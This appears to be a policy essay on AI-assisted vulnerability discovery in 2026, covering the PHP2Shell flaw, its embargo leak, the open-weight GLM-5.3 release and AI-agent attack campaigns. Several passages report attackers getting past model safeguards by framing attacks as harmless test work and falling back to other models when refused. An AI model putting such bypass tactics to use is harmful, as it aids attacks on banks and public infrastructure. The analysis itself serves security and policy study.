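PHP limits how much memory each web request may use and stops any request that exceeds the limit. If PHP stops a request while updating its own internal records, it can leave those records incomplete, and the code that cleans up afterwards may use them as if they were complete. Hackaday traces the idea of abusing this limit to the researcher Stefan Esser in 2004.

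In 2024, a developer working for PHP noticed signs of the problem while fixing flaws that an outside audit had found. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that nobody knew of a practical attack, so the developers worked on clearer problems first. Every proposed repair also had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to other people's PHP extensions. The work stalled because the developers couldn't agree on a repair. The PHP project later accepted that this was an organizational failure. The project is small for software this important, with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

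On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit at the PHP Foundation's request. Calif was working under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects security engineers as well as AI models. The engineers check findings before maintainers see them and help write and test patches. This addresses the shortage of people that had slowed repairs under Glasswing.

On August 11, Calif's Ryan Austin reported a way to run code on a server using the weakness from 2024. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The Google-owned security firm Wiz reported another way on August 24, and OpenAI reported one more on September 18. The computer scientist Sundararajan says Wiz used in-house models.

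Austin had found the first bug with a generally available model, but Hackaday says he succeeded only because he knew PHP's long history of memory-limit bugs and could point the model in the right direction. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and reports that Calif used an unreleased OpenAI model to exploit the flaws. So an expert could find the weakness with a public model, but the exploits came from a model that attackers couldn't get. This fits the evidence from Mythos Preview, where the case for withholding was stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. However, Calif's use of the stronger model doesn't show that Sol would have failed to exploit the flaws.

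PHP's developers took 71 days to release a public fix after Austin's report, although they made it their top priority. OpenAI said the fix required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the PHP team was already using Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, but that a person made every decision and worked on every patch. The delay was therefore not due to a lack of access to models.

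### How the secret got out

The foundation planned to release the fixes on October 22. Distributors, which package PHP for many of its users, received them in advance so that people could update at the same time. The plan failed over about 23 hours. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* combines the foundation's account with the company's own records of web traffic.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers start circulating online |
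| October 20, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| October 21, 07:41 | The security firm Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

Chainguard had received the fix early as a distributor. By publishing it, the firm let attackers compare old and new versions for more than six hours before other users could update. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not only customers. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant who posted the identification numbers on a forum apologized and said a contact had told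 them there was no embargo.

Somebody may have known about the flaws earlier still, because on October 17 an attacker tried to exploit PHP2Shell against one of Amazon's decoy servers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details. The people preparing the fix might have leaked them, or the attacker might have found the flaw independently, as Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all did within two weeks of one another. DT Next's *What Is PHP?* quotes OpenAI's claim that, as far as it knew, frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The attempt came 67 days after Austin's report, so it doesn't contradict that claim, but it suggests that the embargo wasn't protecting everyone by the end.

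Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has since proposed for flaws that affect many products at once. Maintainers and technical partners first build and test a fix. They then warn affected organizations, bring in governments, tell a wider group of distributors and operators, and help people install the fix after release. Early warning is useful, but each recipient could leak the flaw. If 100 organizations each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent.

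### Millions of attempts, few confirmed break-ins

Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*, the number reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late that day. Cloudflare was part of the coordinated response, and DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı* reports that it had turned on filters against the attack about nine hours before the announcement.

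A recorded attempt can be a harmless scan or an attack on something else. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third of them carried labels describing them as defensive checks. Fastly also spent an hour measuring traffic that matched two patterns defenders had been sharing as signs of the attack. Attacks on an unrelated flaw made up 98.6 percent of the matches for one pattern and 99.9 percent for the other. Cloudflare may have sorted its traffic more carefully, but the millions of attempts it reported can't be treated as attacks that nearly succeeded.

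Most real attempts to exploit the flaws probably failed. The layout of a server's memory depends on its version of PHP, its extensions and the application it runs, so an exploit built for one server rarely works on another. Hacktron, a security firm that sells AI-assisted testing, notes in its review of October that Wiz had seen no successful PHP2Shell attacks in its own data. But Fastly warns that success and failure can look the same from outside the server.

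The clearest break-ins were on devices that few people think of as web servers. On October 26, the security firm Dream reported that an attacker had taken full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea by combining PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto's researchers confirmed Dream's results. Check Point later found attacks on its security gateways going back to October 30. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that some of these attacks involved destructive tools.

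By mid-November, some of the experts in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* thought the threat had been overblown. The small number of known compromises gives their view some support, but a firewall protects all the computers behind it, so 24 compromised firewalls could expose far more than 24 computers. More break-ins may also be discovered later.

Evidence that AI helped the attackers is much weaker than evidence that it helped the researchers. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's machines but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Fastly saw one scanning tool go from version 4.0 to 7.2 in about eleven hours, which might suggest AI assistance, but the company couldn't be certain and found the traffic itself ordinary. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers breached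 the government-affiliated network. If so, they may have had the skill to do it without a model. The first premise of the restriction argument is that models give attackers real uplift, and PHP2Shell therefore supports it only indirectly, through what researchers managed to do with AI.

Precautions caused most of the visible disruption. A British minister told the House of Lords that 32 government services were unavailable and four partly unavailable, largely because departments had taken systems down to apply updates. The prime minister's office stressed that this "does not mean they were hacked", as LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* reports. In the Netherlands, the Port of Rotterdam and many hospitals took their websites offline, according to The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026). Australia's cyber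 agency took down the site that carried its guidance on the flaws.

These outages count as harm from the flaws even where no attacker got in. They happened partly because a fix has to be published before most people can install it.

### Which servers stayed open

Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67 percent in the first week, but that nearly half of the affected organizations were still vulnerable. In mid-November, the scanning company Censys put the number of exposed servers at over 50 million and said more than half remained unpatched. The companies probably see different groups of machines, and Wiz's data is likely weighted toward its own customers, who can afford a security firm.

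Old versions of PHP made patching harder. Tom's Hardware reports that 73 percent of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) says that version 8.1 and older no longer receive updates, but that the security team made an exception and published minimal source-code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Several outlets said that unsupported versions would get no official fix, which is correct except for those three. People who build PHP themselves can use the official fixes, and some Linux distributors supply their own. But Calif showed that the attack worked on versions as old as 5.4, so many servers depend on a distributor to supply a fix or on their owner to upgrade.

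PHP is even harder to find inside other products. By October 28, the Dutch cybersecurity center was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354.

### Adapting the exploit to a new target

Servers differ slightly, so an attacker with a working exploit still has to adapt it to each new kind of target. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models did this in hours, while the open models failed.

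This is some of the episode's most direct evidence for restricting capable models. Anyone could study the fix after October 21, so keeping the flaw secret no longer helped. The work needed to adapt the attack still protected many unpatched servers, and in Hacktron's test only the closed models could do that work. An attacker with such a model could in principle adapt one exploit to many different servers, including ones not important enough to justify a specialist's time.

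The result supports keeping this ability from attackers, but doesn't show that a developer must withhold the whole model. Monitoring and safeguards might be enough for a closed model if they work reliably, but they don't always. Mother Jones recounts a report that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, using models from Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). The hackers got around some of the safeguards by presenting the attacks as work in harmless test environments.

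Hacktron expects the gap between open and closed models to narrow. When it compared models on a different exploit in July, the only models to complete the attack were Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, both closed. Two open models, Kimi 2.7 and GLM 5.2, escaped the target's sandbox but did not finish. The tester tentatively estimated that open models were about four months behind. In a separate test on finding flaws, Hacktron found that open models still trailed, but the gap was narrow and closing fast.

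The PHP result is consistent with GLM-5.3's success against Firefox that autumn, because an open model can be good enough to attack a browser and still fail against an unfamiliar server. Everyone on the same release of Firefox runs nearly the same program, and GLM-5.3 had a copy to practice on. Someone attacking a PHP server usually has to work without seeing its memory or knowing exactly how its owner built it.

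### What else broke in October

Four other serious problems became public within a week of PHP2Shell. Sundararajan reports that some security professionals called the month "Black October". Hacktron reviewed what had happened with each problem by the end of the month.

| Problem | Fixed or blocked | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Brotli, a data-compression library | October 21 | Listed as exploited by the US government, with few public details |
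| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attacks from October 17, some installing cryptocurrency miners |
| GitLab, which hosts programmers' code | October 21 | None reported for this flaw |
| eMudhra, which issues website certificates | October 17 | None confirmed |

The eMudhra failure had nothing to do with AI. The company had badly generated eight of the secret keys it used to vouch for websites. One was the number 4, when it should have been a random number more than a hundred digits long. Since April 2025, anyone could have worked out the keys from public certificates without an AI model. Chrome blocked the keys within two hours of the report, but software that doesn't check for blocked certificates may keep trusting them for much longer.

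The Plex attacks succeeded mainly because the victims had not installed a fix that had been available for ten weeks. Attacks began about a day after a researcher published a description of the flaws. Better models might shorten that gap, but the victims had already had time to update. The Brotli and GitLab flaws surfaced in the same week as PHP's, but that does not show that AI was responsible.

AI's effect is much clearer in the number of flaws that companies now report. In October, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in a single batch. The previous record, set in September, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. Mother Jones cites Epoch AI figures showing that critical flaws across large technology companies and open-source projects rose from a couple of dozen a month a few years ago to about 600 now.

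By October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, according to figures that Hackaday collected. The US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities that year. That is about 0.65 percent, but such a low share doesn't show that nearly all the flaws AI finds are harmless.

But the ratio falls when defenders find more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many as before. Suppose a company fixes 400 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 26 of them, or 6.5 percent. If AI then finds 3,600 more that nobody exploits, the ratio drops to 0.65 percent, although the victims are no better off. Some of those 3,600 may also have gone unexploited because the company fixed them.

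The catalog doesn't measure damage either. It includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, and a flaw gets one entry whether attackers used it against one organization or ten thousand. It can also list flaws fixed in earlier years, so some of the 26 may not be among the 4,000. Attackers had also had only weeks to exploit October's 1,400. The 26 are a sensible place for a busy administrator to start, which is how Hackaday uses them, but they provide little evidence about whether releasing a model would be safe.

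### Did AI close the hole or open it?

OpenAI presents PHP2Shell as an example of what it calls the Defender's Window, a limited period in which defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equivalent ones. By this account, the system mostly worked, since researchers found the flaws more than two months before the first known attack and few confirmed break-ins followed. IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站* reports that OpenAI also announced $1 billion in subsidized access for organizations that provide critical services but have little money for security.

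Tom's Hardware raises the opposite possibility, that without AI the flaws might never have been exploitable and so were effectively harmless. Joseph Perry, a security consultant, told IT Brew for *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era* that time and complexity had been the only obstacles and that AI turned them into "a compute bill". Sundararajan stresses the burden on the volunteers who had to write patches quickly, and worries that AI companies can profit by selling tools for both attack and defense.

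Attackers would probably have found the flaw before long, so leaving it alone was no longer safe. Esser's idea had been public for 22 years, and a generally available model was enough to help an expert find the first bug. Three teams reported the same weakness within two weeks, though they weren't fully independent, since OpenAI and Calif used the same company's models.

The complaint about volunteers is stronger, though it fits the months after the discovery better than the two years before. The original delay came from disagreement over how to fix one problem, and the flood of reports came later. From July on, PHP published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. On November 19, it fixed another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, although those need unusual settings to exploit. Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,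 wrote that the process for fixing PHP had been too slow and manual to cope with what was coming.

By a rough calculation, the window leaves little time for installing fixes. If it opened on August 11 and lasts four months, as Hacktron's July estimate of the open-weight lag would suggest, it closes on December 11, after 122 days. Writing and testing the fix took 71 of those days, which leaves 51 for installing it. After 29 of those 51 days, more than half of the servers Censys counted were still vulnerable. Keeping the strongest models from attackers for another month would help owners who are about to update, but it would give no lasting protection to a server still running an abandoned version of PHP next year.

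## The open-weight release of GLM-5.3

In July, Hacktron tentatively estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones at building a working exploit. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, provided a test of that estimate. Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. It published them after the two weeks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, so the time until its release is roughly how long withholding Mythos Preview kept that ability from the public. The release also provides some early evidence of what attackers do once they can download such a model.

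### How much time withholding gained

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 after 129 days and published the weights after about 143 days, a little under five months.

Cheng and colleagues had predicted that comparable models would take 6 to 12 months to spread, but the GLM-5.3 weights appeared about three months after that prediction. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that "those models have now arrived". The head start was 25 days shorter than the 24 weeks that had the best result in Landolt and colleagues' game.

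Some defenders used the time much better than others. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April alone. By around the time Z.ai published its weights, the maintainers of hundreds of open-source projects had together fixed about the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic.

The figure of 143 days is based on a comparison between withholding Mythos Preview and publishing its weights in April, but Anthropic was never likely to publish them. The more realistic alternative was to sell access with safeguards and monitoring. Attackers would have gained less from that than from open weights, so the figure overstates how much withholding the model denied them.

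Z.ai's own delay was much shorter. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai gave selected partners early access and added systems to screen requests, monitor the model's work and make it refuse malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove such safeguards, and Kumari reports that several developers published modified versions within days.

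The two-week delay left users little or no time to install fixes, because maintainers took about that long, on average, to patch a serious flaw reported by Anthropic. PHP's developers took 71 days to release one fix. Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Many of Z.ai's reports probably joined queues that Anthropic's had already lengthened.

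Z.ai argued that defenders needed the model too. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because the leading American models had declined to help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* recounts the episode and reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

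### How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the benchmark based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had failed at all of them.

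Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. This took the model a day and a researcher less than an hour. In other sessions, it found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Anthropic supports restrictions, and it chose these individual successes, as well as a smaller version's exploits of old Chrome flaws for about $20. But Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox independently support the main finding.

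GLM-5.3 appears weaker than newer closed models. Z.ai published its own comparison with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The security firm Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several dependent stages.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Newer closed model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score (Z.ai) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed with a six-hour limit (Z.ai) | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
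| Multi-stage attack scenarios (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 |

The ExploitBench score includes credit for partial progress, so it is much higher than GLM-5.3's 12 percent success rate at complete exploits. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Irregular's two assessments did not use identical scenarios, so the results of 3 of 13 and 9 of 10 are only roughly comparable.

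The ExploitGym result also casts some doubt on whether GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had three times as long per task in Z.ai's test as Mythos Preview had in Anthropic's, but completed 27 fewer tasks. The two companies probably used different tools and settings, but the comparison suggests that the models are closer on Chrome's JavaScript engine than on a wider range of software. KrASIA reports that Z.ai considers GLM-5.3 better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply.

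Even GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws may depend partly on memory. Irregular examined the model's successful runs on open-source code and found that code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of them. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* notes that this raises doubts about whether the model had really discovered the flaws. A model that remembers an earlier version of a library, or a later fix, has a much easier task than one reading unfamiliar code. But memory can't explain all of its success, because GLM-5.3 also found unpublished flaws in Firefox and in device drivers.

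### How far behind are open models?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the open-weight lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak cryptography. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience to suitable for specialists with ten years of it. A model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a long attack on a simulated network, such as "The Last Ones".

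The institute found that GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The table also includes two estimates by CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models.

| Open model | Test | Closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
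| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, cyber benchmarks | Leading US models | About 4 months |

The two AISI tests gave different results because they require different abilities. In a short task, a model can easily start again after a mistake. In a 32-step attack, it has to keep track of what it has learned, recover from dead ends and get every necessary step right. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

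The shorter lag is probably the better estimate for exploit writing, because building one exploit is more like a hard short task than a campaign across a network. An attacker who wants the model to run a whole operation unaided may have to wait longer. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

A single figure for the lag can be misleading because the lag varies by task. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts it six months behind in general ability, compared with four months in cyber. On one set of ten hacking scenarios, described in *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, the older GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6.

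The lag can also shrink suddenly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not complete an exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. Some commentators took this as a sign that fears about open models were exaggerated. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 was completing exploits in 12 percent of attempts. A model with that success rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing on all 41 flaws, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although the testers' setups may have differed.

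*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. The model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent, apparently more than Z.ai had intended. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

This makes it harder to predict the next lag. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that, after China proposed export limits on such technology, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive skills, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. If other Chinese developers do the same, the lag could grow again. But GLM-5.3's weights will remain available, and another group with enough computing power could train them further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. A longer lag would only delay access to abilities beyond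 GLM-5.3's level.

CAISI's four-month figure compares GLM-5.3 with American models, some of which are available only to vetted users. For security researchers without that access, the gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed model they can use is smaller, and GLM-5.3 may be the better choice for some tasks.

### What AI added to real attacks

CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in October that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American semiconductor and defense companies. The group used ARTEX, an open-source tool that connects a language model to hacking software and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX ran mainly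 on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, alongside a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike counted about 140 compromised organizations, some with only moderate confidence. The company confirmed that the attackers went on to install malware or explore the network at nine of them.

AI mainly added speed and breadth. A person typing commands typically manages up to 40 an hour, but with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have been useless, so the attackers weren't necessarily 40 times as productive. But the agents could try several ways into an organization at once and switch when one failed. In a report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike concludes that this probably lets one operator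 attack more targets with more techniques than would be feasible by hand. A human operator still directed the work in Chinese, at one point telling the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software.

Running the agents was probably cheap too. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the agents that planned the work used about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI paid about $85 per 100 million tokens to run Opus 4.6 on a simulated network, and estimated that the same number of tokens would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, the planning would have cost about $1,200 with Opus and $17 with DeepSeek. The actual cost depends on the exact model and how much text it wrote, but a difference this large makes it affordable to attack organizations that would not have been worth $1,200.

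Experts disagree about how skilled the attackers were. CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda has targeted governments since 2021, while Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for people who rely on tools that others wrote. AI helped an experienced group work faster if CrowdStrike is right, but if Nambiar is right, it let less capable people attack foreign ministries. The second possibility is closer to what Baloo described as the strongest case for restriction.

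In either case, the campaign is little evidence for or against withholding Mythos Preview. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a model from the previous year that was already behind the frontier then. If Vapor Panda used a similar model, it carried out the campaign without the exploit-writing skill that had worried Anthropic. Still, ARTEX appears from its documentation to work with many models, so its users could replace DeepSeek with GLM-5.3 or something stronger without building a new system.

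In late September, about a month after Z.ai published the weights, an attacker whose tools included GLM-5.3 began attacking South Korean financial organizations. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that investigators found the attacker's session records on servers left open to the internet. ARTEX, the system that probably carried out the attacks, relied on a small DeepSeek model, and the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in other sessions. The report does not show that the break-ins depended on GLM-5.3.

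Straiker, a security startup, attributes the automated attacks on Latin American financial institutions to CyberCartel. The group has been active since at least 2012 and used to work mostly by hand and with fixed scripts. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* describes how the group's new system gave different models different jobs, with one Claude model coordinating the rest. Agents gathered information about targets, chose methods of attack and collected stolen passwords and customer data. The system's records listed more than 200 flaws in the targets' websites and other systems, some previously undocumented.

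If Claude refused a request, the system tried Moonshot's Kimi, and if Kimi refused too, it ran attack code the group had written in advance. Refusals might therefore have made an attack less flexible, but they didn't end it. Anthropic could at least revoke the group's Claude credential once Straiker reported it, whereas nobody can revoke access to a model running on an attacker's own computers.

The widely reported figure of 400 institutions counts targets, not confirmed breaches, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*. Straiker gave no figure for how many institutions the group had entered or how much money it had taken. The database Straiker recovered held 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that both the damage and the attribution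 need independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* adds that the group does not appear to have used Mythos.

Attacks of this kind also began before GLM-5.3 existed. Trend Micro traced a campaign in Latin America that used AI agents back to late 2025. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October. The timing fits GLM-5.3's release in late August, but it also fits ARTEX, which Google's researchers had been seeing in break-ins since late August. ARTEX is a simpler explanation because the known ARTEX attacks ran mainly on DeepSeek. Better detection might also account for some of the increase.

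Together, these cases are good evidence that AI lets attackers work faster and attack more targets. They are much weaker evidence for withholding the most capable models, because the attackers mostly used models that anyone could already get.

### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects AI*, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of the existing trend rather than a sudden jump. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release.

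Lambert also accused those who warn about open models of predicting that current ones would cripple digital infrastructure and cause unprecedented harm, a falsifiable prediction that he thought likely to fail. Critics replied that the people he had in mind had never predicted a true disaster. In his October reassessment, Lambert revisited their statements. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert found more reasonable. Anthropic had written in April that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe".

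Lambert largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was too vague and perhaps the wrong word for what he now expected, an expensive period in which the industry has to change how it works with software. He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and by October 30 he thought the trouble had mostly been of the first kind.

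Anthropic's September warning is easier to defend than the predictions Lambert attacked. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors. That can be true even if few of those actors have used them yet, and Lambert also expected more incidents. Anthropic and Lambert mainly disagree about how much damage will follow. If Anthropic's April warning of severe fallout is right, investigators should start finding attackers who used an open model to write new exploits they could not have written themselves, and the damage should go well beyond the existing trend. If Lambert is right, attacks should keep increasing, but mostly in familiar forms that companies can contain at some cost.

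The rarer the feared attacks would be, the longer it takes to tell whether the model causes them. Suppose an open model at this level causes, on average, one attack a year that takes down public infrastructure. The chance of seeing no such attack in five weeks would still be about 91 percent, so a month without one would be almost no evidence. That chance would fall to 5 percent only after three years. If the model caused one attack a month instead, it would fall to 5 percent after three months. The weights had been out for about nine weeks by the time of Lambert's reassessment, and at one attack a month, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 13 percent. So the evidence had begun to count against the most alarming forecasts, but hardly at all against a rarer catastrophe.

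By about March 2027, six months after GLM-5.3's release, security firms should have investigated enough break-ins to say whether exploits written by open models have become common. At least one attacker was using GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release, and CrowdStrike published its findings on Vapor Panda 12 days after the campaign began. Some intrusions will take longer to discover, especially those meant for spying. A three-year test for rare disasters is less practical because stronger models will have replaced GLM-5.3 long before the test ends.

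Even if few attacks occur in the year after GLM-5.3's release, that would not fully show what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had been released in April. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the makers of major browsers and operating systems had been able to search their own code with Mythos Preview for almost five months. In April, attackers using Mythos Preview would have been searching software that still contained the 423 flaws Mozilla fixed that month. Lambert's comparison works better for organizations that hadn't installed the fixes by August, because their systems were about as exposed as they had been in the spring.

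## Who holds vulnerability knowledge when access is restricted

For almost five months in 2026, Anthropic and the organizations it had chosen could search software for flaws with a model that very few others had. They fixed many of the flaws they found, but they also learned of thousands that nobody has fixed yet. Whoever holds a restricted model therefore accumulates knowledge of unfixed flaws in other people's software, and decides who hears about each one and when.

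### Thousands of unfixed flaws

Of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 4,458 still had no known fix as of November 2. Most of these are presumably still known only to Anthropic, the maintainer and sometimes an outside security firm. Anthropic says it and its partners have also confirmed many flaws that they haven't yet had the capacity to report to maintainers. Based on its public counts, there could be up to about 4,100 of these, but the real number is probably a good deal lower because the confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers already knew about.

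Anthropic has a fair reason to hold some reports back, since several maintainers have asked it to slow down. But maintainers can't fix a flaw or warn anyone about it until they know it exists.

Other companies with access to Mythos models also hold knowledge of vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that Athena, a tool from Chainguard, confirmed over a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour Mythos run. Most let an attacker run code without logging in. Microsoft has struggled with flaws in its own products, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. In April alone, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, and in May a manager told engineers they were in "a mad dash" to catch up.

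A store of vulnerability knowledge is worth stealing because a thief who copied it would not need the model. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread using an exploit that hackers had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of America's electronic spying.

### How a government decides what to keep

The NSA deliberately collected zero-days, and Healey and Daniel (2026) write in *After the Flood* that the US government was one of their earliest and most prolific users. However, the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's maker. American agencies now use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw. Its charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favors disclosure unless the government has "a demonstrable, overriding interest"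 in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

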